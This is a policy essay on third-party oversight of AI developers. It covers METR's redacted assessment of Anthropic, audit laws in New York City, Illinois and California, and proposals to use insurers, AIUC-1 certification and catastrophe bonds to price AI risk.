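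The redactions also make METR's own work harder to check. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together, so another team might read it differently. In Gujarat, back-checks worked because a second person could take the same measurement at the same factory. Here, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the most important part of the analysis, so readers have to trust METR's competence as well as its honesty.

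On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full text. If it read the text in confidence, the committee could judge whether the redactions were reasonable without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. It would need its own technical advisers to judge whether METR had drawn the right conclusions.

### Does criticism cost METR its access?

Anthropic has so far not punished METR for unwelcome findings. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and had overlooked ways AI could speed up research considerably. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access to the company for 11 weeks.

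This suggests that q in the inequality, the added chance of losing the client over an adverse finding, was low. An assessor that expects to keep a client it criticizes has less reason to hold criticism back. But this is only one case, and the criticism was mainly of Anthropic's reasoning. A finding that might delay a product would be a harder test. Anthropic also decided how much of the later report the public could read, so METR could keep its access and still be unable to publish much of its evidence.

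METR harshly criticised one developer in the May review, but admitted in a footnote in the Hugging Face report that worries about future cooperation affected how it wrote about another. Both are probably true of many honest assessors. METR deserves credit for the admission, but readers can't use it to correct the report because METR didn't say which judgement calls were affected or which way they went.

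### Are the evaluators too close to the developers?

Some critics worry more about the relationships between AI evaluators and developers than about their contracts. The two groups belong to a small community, and critics point to shared offices, marriages, common funders and job moves between the two sides. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Paul Christiano, who founded the center after working at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

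Christiano's background is in AI safety, and he may make the Foundation a more demanding overseer of OpenAI. But METR's staff may well find it harder to criticise an institution with a former colleague on its board. This connection is not evidence that anyone altered a finding.

METR's defenders reply that the expertise is scarce. Few people understand how developers train and monitor frontier models, and most of them learned it at a developer or alongside people who work at one. An assessor with no such ties might find much less, and its honesty would then be of limited use to readers. Scarcity is a strong explanation for the ties, but it doesn't make them harmless. It also means that few people can check the assessors' work.

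The second reply is that METR takes no money from developers. This removes the pressure that did the most obvious damage at credit rating agencies, but evaluators could still be influenced by friendships, the prospect of future jobs or the need for access. A rule against payments from a company also would not automatically cover gifts from its shareholders, whose wealth depends on its success. An evaluator that wants its funding to prove its independence would need to apply its policy to donors as well as clients.

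Personal ties are easier to manage than dependence on access, because an evaluator can deal with them without the developer's consent, whereas METR has no other source of access to OpenAI. The teams are small. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. An organisation with $71 million in commitments should often be able to staff such a team without anyone who is married to an employee of the developer or is looking for a job there. Where it can't, it can disclose the connection and ask someone without such ties to review the most contested judgements.

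## Laws that require or license AI auditors

METR and Apollo Research could examine OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies invited them. A law can require developers to admit an auditor. Illinois passed such a law in July 2026, and two months later California created a system for approving and registering AI auditors. No one has completed an audit under either law yet, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, long enough for researchers to study the results.

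### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to test the software for racial and gender bias, and must post a summary of the results on its website.

The main result is an impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours each group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. Lawmakers hoped applicants would read the audits and employers would choose fairer software as a result.

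Few employers posted audit reports or the notices they must give applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Wright and colleagues could not show that any particular employer had broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two companies could therefore use identical software and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer broke the law, fell outside it or doesn't use such software at all. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered its follow-up emails, 23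 said the law didn't apply to them.

### Good results get published

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

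An employer may have good financial reasons to hide a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination lawsuit that costs the employer far more.

Hidden audits distort the public record much as shopping for credit ratings did. If half of all tools had a ratio below 0.8, and employers published every good result but only one in 20 bad ones, about 5% of published audits would show a ratio that low.

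Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and judged them inadequate as tests of bias. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and leaving them out can change the result. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. But if it also advances 25 of 100 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio is 0.7. Old results are also hard to check, because the city keeps no central collection of audits and some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address.

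### What the city checked

The city department that enforces the law waited for complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

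The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had at least tried to comply by publishing an audit, and the department knew little about what employers that hadn't published one were doing.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 potential violations concerned the auditors' independence. Their firm sells bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. It cited a lack of resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But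 a department that mostly waits for complaints would find little evidence of compliance or non-compliance.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois?

Illinois passed its law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but Illinois was the first state to also require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

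The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

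This test is harder to evade than New York's. An employer can avoid Local Law 144 by giving its software less weight in hiring decisions, but a developer can't change how much computing it has already used. Still, the amount of computing may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. In December 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Act counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so Anthropic's count may differ from the one the Act requires.

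A company with one model above the compute threshold still needs an audit, but the safety plan that the auditor checks has to cover only the models above the threshold. A more capable model that was trained more efficiently could therefore be left out. Outsiders may not be able to tell which models are above the threshold. Anthropic wrote that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. If a developer publishes no safety report for a new model, readers may face a version of null compliance, in which they can't tell whether the developer has broken the law or the law doesn't cover the model.

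### What the Illinois auditor examines

The Act requires each large developer to publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. The developer must explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, what results would count as too dangerous, how it protects its models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.

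The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties and followed its own plan, but does not certify that any model is safe. Suppose a developer plans to delay any model that helps beginners complete more than 30% of the steps in making a weapon. If it releases a model that scored 35%, the auditor should report the violation. But if the plan's limit is 60%, the developer complies with it when releasing a model that scored 55%, and the auditor's task doesn't include judging whether 60% is reasonable.

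TÜV Rheinland's work for the breast implant maker PIP had a similar focus on procedures. An auditor in Illinois should be better able to notice deception, because the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. METR had to negotiate for this kind of access. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises.

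The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor must check compliance with that rule, so the audit could go beyond checking paperwork. For example, an Illinois auditor could compare a company's public and private estimates of how much AI has sped up its progress, such as Anthropic's, and decide whether the public estimate misled readers about the risk. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so many cases would require judgement.

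The final report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain what the auditor examined, name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest.

### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". An auditor with shares in the developer would clearly have one, but an accounting firm that also sells the developer tax advice might not. After Enron, Congress listed services that auditors could not sell to their clients. The Illinois Act has no such list. It also does not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, and it does not bar an auditor's staff from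 negotiating for jobs with the developer.

The ban on results-based pay removes most of B in the earlier inequality, but a developer can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes without explaining why. Probably only a handful of companies will need these audits, so a specialist firm could lose a large part of its business if one client left. A big accounting firm would depend less on any one developer, but would have more services to sell to that developer.

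Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This is similar to METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that the Act gives the auditor no express right to tell readers whether the missing parts mattered.

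State officials may not see much more than the public. The Act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "subject to the redactions" the developer may make. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. But nothing in the Act clearly entitles them to the full text. This seems a mistake, since officials with the full text could check the redactions in confidence.

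If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own safety plan, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, and it creates no body to inspect auditors' work, as the PCAOB does for auditors of public companies. A dishonest auditor would still risk its reputation and perhaps an ordinary fraud case, but only if someone discovered what it had done.

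### California licenses the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, including by licensing them, but do not require any developer to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits but will not license auditors.

The first law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply for this status, what they need to qualify and how they can lose it. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and can manage its conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but may not accept a fee that depends on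 the result. It must also be operationally independent of the company and free of its control.

Each IVO will report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance, but it does not have to tell the state what its audits found. The agency can withdraw an IVO's status for misrepresentations in an audit report, but it may rarely learn of any unless a client or employee complains.

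The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only those on the register may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also bars auditors from having a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and from auditing a system that they helped design or run. Firms of licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

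The auditor must describe in its report any gaps in the evidence and access it received, which helps protect against vague assurances. But the report goes to the client, who isn't required by either law to publish it. A company could therefore commission several audits and publish only the most favorable one. Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 doesn't expressly ban fees that depend on the result, although its general independence rule probably excludes most of them.

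If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against staff who do. An auditor's own staff are probably the best source of evidence, since clients have little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient.

The register may be expensive. The Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final scheme is different and may cost less, but the law lets the agency charge auditors enough to recover its reasonable costs. If it had to recover $5 million a year from 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a small non-profit might not be able to afford.

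### What California took out

AB 1405 originally barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the client for a job a few days later. The law still bars a developer's former employees, for 12 months after they leave, from auditing work for which they had significant responsibility there.

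A year's wait seems a small burden for removing one of the more obvious reasons to please a client. The weaker rule has a practical defence, because qualified people are scarce and some might refuse audit work if it closed off jobs at the main employers in their field. But the longer ban would have applied only to the companies a person had audited.

SB 813 was cut back more than AB 1405. An early version would have let private bodies certify AI models and might have protected the developers of certified models from some lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A mid-2026 version, described in a California Assembly analysis, still included a new state commission and "advanced safety" standards that went beyond existing law. The final law has neither, and it gives developers no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant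 but not conclusive evidence.

The legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also to seek a lenient certifier. If a developer has a 10% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, complete protection is worth about $100 million to it, so it would pay a large premium to a certifier that was sure to approve it. If an audit only helps in court, reducing the chance of losing from 10% to 9%, it is still worth $10 million, probably far more than its price. So even the final law gives developers some reason to look for a lenient auditor.

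### Virginia and the European Union

Virginia's legislature has so far only directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a proposal in early 2027.

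Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as a suitable existing one, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and didn't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could use it to avoid an unwelcome test by not searching hard. The results go to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question a weak explanation.

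This is a different task from an Illinois audit, in which the auditor could discover that a developer had ignored its own safety plan. An evaluator working under the code could discover a danger that the plan never mentioned, so a developer could pass one assessment and fail the other.

### How the audit laws compare

The table compares the three places with enacted rules for auditors.

| | New York City | Illinois | California |
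|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The employer | The developer | The client, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The employer | The developer | Usually the client |
| May pay depend on the result? | No | No | Not for IVOs; no express ban for other registered auditors |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Not routinely | Not required | Not required |
| Who sees the report? | The public sees a summary | The public and the state see a redacted copy | The client |
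| What happens to a dishonest auditor? | The law penalises only the employer | The Act sets no penalty for the auditor | An IVO can lose its status; other auditors can lose their registration and face referral to the attorney general |

All three American laws try to stop clients from directly rewarding a favourable result, but they let clients choose the auditor, the practice that caused the most trouble in credit ratings. None requires back-checks or the kind of inspections that seem to have improved company audits. Gujarat's permanent scheme for pollution audits also lacks back-checks, but it at least assigns auditors at random.

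The drafters of these laws may have had a reason to start with light requirements. Nobody can assign auditors at random until several competent ones exist, and a back-check needs a second team with the same expertise and access. California's registration and designation rules could later support both practices. Illinois could immediately require developers to explain a change of auditor, since that needs no new experts.

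### The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of private verification argue that governments shouldn't employ the assessors themselves because they move too slowly and can't pay enough to recruit the people they would need. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would decide what level of safety it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators and pay for its services. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients fell short of the required level of safety.

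Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers certified by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The government would periodically review these bodies and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, was the official source of SB 813, according to an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813* (2026). An early version of the bill linked certification to legal protection, much as Ball's plan did, but the law California enacted is much closer to a professional licence.

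The argument for competition is reasonable if the government can tell which regulators are succeeding. A company that picks the cheapest regulator does no harm if every licensed regulator achieves the required level of safety. But if the government can't measure safety, the cheapest regulator may be the one that checks least.

This is hard to measure because disasters are rare. Suppose a strict regulator reduces its clients' combined chance of a catastrophe to 0.5% a year, while a lax one leaves its clients' chance at 1%. There is about a 93% chance that neither group has a catastrophe in five years. In that case, developers would know which regulator was less demanding, but the two regulators' records would look identical, even though the lax one's clients were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

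The government could look at more frequent events instead, such as minor incidents, or at how many deliberately planted faults each regulator finds. These measures would make the proposal much more convincing, but they require the government to have some of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply. A small expert agency could probably check several private firms more cheaply than it could do all their work. If the government has no experts, the private firms are in effect supervising themselves. New York's department didn't consult the technical advisers it had elsewhere in the city government, and it missed at least 16 potential violations that another public body found in the same audits.

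### Do the standards exist yet?

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has objected that standards for auditing AI do not yet exist. Businesses have an interest in delaying audits, but others make similar points. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", an established phrase in finance. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

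The lack of a legal minimum helped TÜV SÜD defend its approval of the Brumadinho dam, and AI auditors without standards could defend lenient conclusions in the same way. But early AI standards could be bad and hard to change later. California requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers will know things that nobody else does, but they work for companies that will have to follow the rules.

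The objection is weaker against the Illinois audit than against certifying a model as safe. Even without a settled science of AI safety, an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, secured its models as it described, or made public statements that its own documents contradict. Developers and auditors also have about 18 months between the signing of the Act and the start of the audit duty to agree on methods. Waiting for complete standards before requiring audits could take much longer, because few firms will invest in audit services that developers don't have to buy.

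New York City's audit law shows that precise standards aren't enough either. Its rules define the impact ratio exactly, and anyone with the right data can calculate it. The audits still told the public little, because employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, leave bad results unpublished and expect the city to do little checking.

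## Insurers as judges of AI risk

An auditor that a developer hires under the Illinois law will earn its fee whether or not its report is right. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes giving the job to insurers instead, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm to others when the policyholder is legally responsible. The insurer would assess the developer before setting a price and keep monitoring it while the policy ran.

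### What a wrong judgment costs

Suppose a developer says it has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident, but careful tests would suggest the chance is 5%. The developer will stop using any assessor that insists on the higher figure.

In an example with invented figures, a certifier charges $1 million a year. If it accepts the developer's risk estimate and an accident follows, it has a one-in-four chance of being blamed and losing $20 million in future business. An insurer covers the full $200 million loss and charges one and a half times the claims it expects, so its premium would be $3 million at a 1% risk and $15 million at 5%.

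| | Income from accepting the 1% figure | Average yearly loss if the true risk is 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | $1m | $0.25m | Gains $0.75m |
| Insurer | $3m | $10m | Loses $7m |

The certifier and the insurer would each earn nothing if they insisted on 5% and the developer left. The certifier therefore gains by agreeing with its client, but the insurer is better off losing a client that won't pay the right price.

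Weil adds that the government could supervise insurers without becoming expert in AI, by setting a minimum amount of cover and checking that insurers could pay their claims. This seems slightly too optimistic, since checking whether an insurer can pay means estimating how large the claims might be. But that is still easier than judging whether a private certifier has been too lenient.

### The insurers' record

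Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on many electrical products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand real safety. But AI can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a rogue model.

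Weil also credits insurers with building the inspection systems behind boiler safety, but gives no figures for the explosions they prevented. The TÜV firms' predecessors worked for boiler owners, so insurers weren't the only possible inspectors.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the 90% fall in US road deaths per mile over the 20th century. Insurers contributed by funding crash ratings and lobbying for airbags, but roads and medical care improved too, so insurers were responsible for only part of the fall. Dattani and Kvist also have a commercial interest in the argument. They founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, and Trout has worked for it.

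Nuclear power offers better evidence that insurers can judge a rare risk with little data. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that in the 1970s insurers estimated a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest US government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. A country with 100 reactors would expect an incident every four years at the insurers' rate and every 200 years at the government's. The insurers' estimate was roughly right. But frontier models change much faster than reactors, so insurers have less time to learn from each one.

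### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions more than offset this effect.

Insurers can help most when a company has too little reason to be careful. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, even if it causes $10 billion of damage. If it had to insure the full amount, its premium would reflect damage it could otherwise ignore. Competition can also weaken a developer's reasons to be careful, since it bears the whole cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefits. Trout finds both problems in frontier AI but doubts that insurers will correct them unless governments intervene. AIUC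 did not fund Trout's paper.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical, arguing from experience with cybersecurity that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. In a 2026 reply, Trout concedes one of the worst examples, that after some cyberattacks insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder because the findings could become evidence of negligence.

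In the earlier example, suppose the victims of an accident would win their lawsuit only half the time. The insurer's expected claims are then $5 million a year. Better lawyers who cut the victims' chances from a half to a quarter would save the insurer $2.5 million a year, as much as a safety programme that halved the risk of an accident. If the lawyers cost less than the programme, the insurer has a financial reason to choose them.

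An insurer also has no reason to price harm for which its client isn't liable. If a court would blame the user, or if victims can't trace their losses to a particular model, the insurer pays nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes even when nobody can prove negligence, and would require more disclosure so that companies could less easily hide bad news.

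Trout also points out that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic protections that clients must have. Even a crude premium based on a company's size and activity could discourage reckless growth. But it would be the same for a careful developer and a careless one of equal size and activity, so the public couldn't use it to judge which was safer.

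### How much an insurer can lose

Most policies limit how much the insurer pays, and this affects how closely it examines the risk. If the policy in the example paid at most $25 million, the difference between a 1% and a 5% risk would be worth $1 million a year to the insurer instead of $8 million. A $2 million inspection that could distinguish the two risks would be worth buying for the full policy but not for the limited one, so even an honest insurer might not check.

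An insurer can't lose more than its own capital, however large the disaster. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer has $2 billion in capital. The average harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's average loss can't exceed $2 million. Weil accepts that in such cases an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. The liability would have little effect if the catastrophe had already bankrupted the insurer. Disclosure seems more useful, because other experts could challenge the assessment before anything went wrong.

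Trout thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic risks, because customers already punish companies for many everyday failures. Weil would rely on insurers mainly for harms that private capital can cover. The two positions overlap for accidents costing a few billion dollars, which could ruin a developer but which a well-funded group of insurers could pay for.

Insurers may also compete by charging too little. One that ignored a 1% annual risk would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time it could undercut careful rivals, and its staff could collect bonuses on profits that a single accident would wipe out. Fear of losses did not make insurers price terrorism risk properly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

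### AI cover on sale in 2026

Insurers are both adding AI cover and excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Berkshire, Chubb and Travelers are winning state approval for their own exclusions, according to a Y Combinator listing for Klaimee, a start-up that insures AI agents and gains if companies worry about such exclusions.

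Insurers can't assess an AI risk they don't know they are covering. Older policies often don't mention AI, so neither the insurer nor the policyholder can be sure what they cover, a problem Chubb calls "silent AI risk". *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that places most of insurers' exposure to AI agents in policies that were never designed for autonomous systems.

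Other insurers offer explicit cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some Lloyd's of London policies cover losses from chatbot errors. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, according to Recamara's *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (2026). AgentInsured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026) counted at least 12 insurers or programmes with meaningful AI liability cover in April. It lists limits of $9.25 million at Testudo and $25 million at another seller. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC has advertised policies of up to $50 million.

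These amounts may be enough for a business whose chatbot promises the wrong refund, but they are small for a frontier developer. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover, because insurers are unwilling to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the two companies might face. Flo and Rudolf, two founders who spent a month exploring an AI insurance company, concluded that frontier developers were poor customers anyway, because they were mostly large enough to do without outside insurance and understood their own risks much better than an insurer could. The founders also failed to find a reinsurer to back them, and found that the insurance industry relies heavily on past claims, which barely exist for AI.

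Most small and medium-sized businesses buy insurance through a broker they know personally, according to an industry writer whom Flo and Rudolf quote. Public data on what brokers earn for placing AI cover is hard to find. At the usual commission of about 10%, a broker would make $10,000 from a new AI policy with a $100,000 premium, and nothing extra for telling the client that its existing policies were adequate. Ambiguous policy wording makes that advice especially hard for the client to check.

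### Who bears the risk under AIUC-1?

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that businesses deploy, such as customer service systems, not the safety of frontier models in general. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The assessor looks at which payment tools the agent can use and what limits apply, then tries to make it exceed its authority. Someone else could repeat such a test fairly cheaply.

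| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approve auditors | AIUC |
| Gather evidence and write the audit report | An approved auditor, such as Schellman, which the agent's maker chooses |
| Run technical tests and issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Assess the risk for an insurance policy | AIUC |
| Pay claims | Insurers, including some at Lloyd's |

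The security expert Lenny Zeltser criticises this concentration of roles in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The agent's maker also decides which agent and tools the audit covers, and it can meet some of the safety requirements with documents alone. Schellman says it has no conflicts of interest because it only assesses and does not consult. Not consulting removes one source of pressure, but the maker can still choose another auditor next time.

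The company that builds the agent pays AIUC for a one-year certificate, which requires new technical tests every quarter. Kvist broadly confirmed a price of five to six figures in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in AIUC. Dattani said AIUC would also become a managing general agent, a firm that arranges and prices policies on insurers' behalf. The insurers would pay it based on their profit from those policies, so it would earn little or nothing after large losses.

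AIUC does not bear the underwriting risk. Pedowitz Group reports that insurers at Lloyd's back the policies with their own money. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says AIUC keeps a commission on premiums and may also earn contingent commissions, as many brokers do. If its commission on a group of policies would be $2 million in a good year and nothing in a bad one, a $50 million claim would cost the insurers $50 million and AIUC $2 million.

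Kvist answers that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, and AIUC would go out of business. This is a stronger reputation argument than credit rating agencies could make, because the insurers see every claim and have their own money at stake. But this check works slowly when accidents are rare, and in the meantime AIUC earns money from the certificate and again if the certificate leads to a policy.

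The argument fails when a company buys only the certificate, because no insurer loses money if the certificate is wrong. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but thinks many low-risk uses won't need insurance. Readers of an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask whether an insurance policy backs it, and for how much.

AIUC also has ties to organisations that build and test frontier models. Its investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Dattani sits on METR's board. These ties would matter more if AIUC extended its work to frontier developers, as Dattani has suggested it could.

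### Compulsory cover and public money

Developers have little reason to insure against damage they could never pay for, so Weil would make insurance compulsory. The policy would last a year and cover the whole company, and a major change such as a frontier training run would require a new assessment. Weil suggests adding the requirement to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

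A developer could defeat the purpose of an insurance requirement by buying the policy from its own subsidiary. Companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through such subsidiaries, called "pure captives". Trout would bar developers from using them to meet the requirement and would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own together. Since every member would help pay for the others' accidents, each would want the others to be careful. US nuclear operators have such a mutual.

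Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related plan in which developers would share liability for one another's catastrophes, which might lead them to form mutuals on their own. Either arrangement would give developers a reason to inspect their rivals honestly, but not necessarily to publish what they found, since a scandal at one company could hurt them all. Developers may also hesitate to show trade secrets to an insurer whose board includes their competitors.

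Governments could cover losses too large for private insurers. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory public scheme that would charge developers directly, according to their risk. The government would then need the expertise that Weil hopes to leave to the private sector. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic losses but holding it in reserve. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents to help insurers set prices. But a backstop would weaken insurers' incentive to assess the largest risks. If the government paid for all losses above $1 billion, insurers would have no financial reason to care whether an accident cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

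### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also take on the risk, as they already do for some hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity and receive yearly payments from the developer. If a defined AI disaster happened, they would lose some or all of their money, which would help pay for the damage. Because the money would be set aside in advance, a disaster couldn't bankrupt the payer, as it might an insurer.

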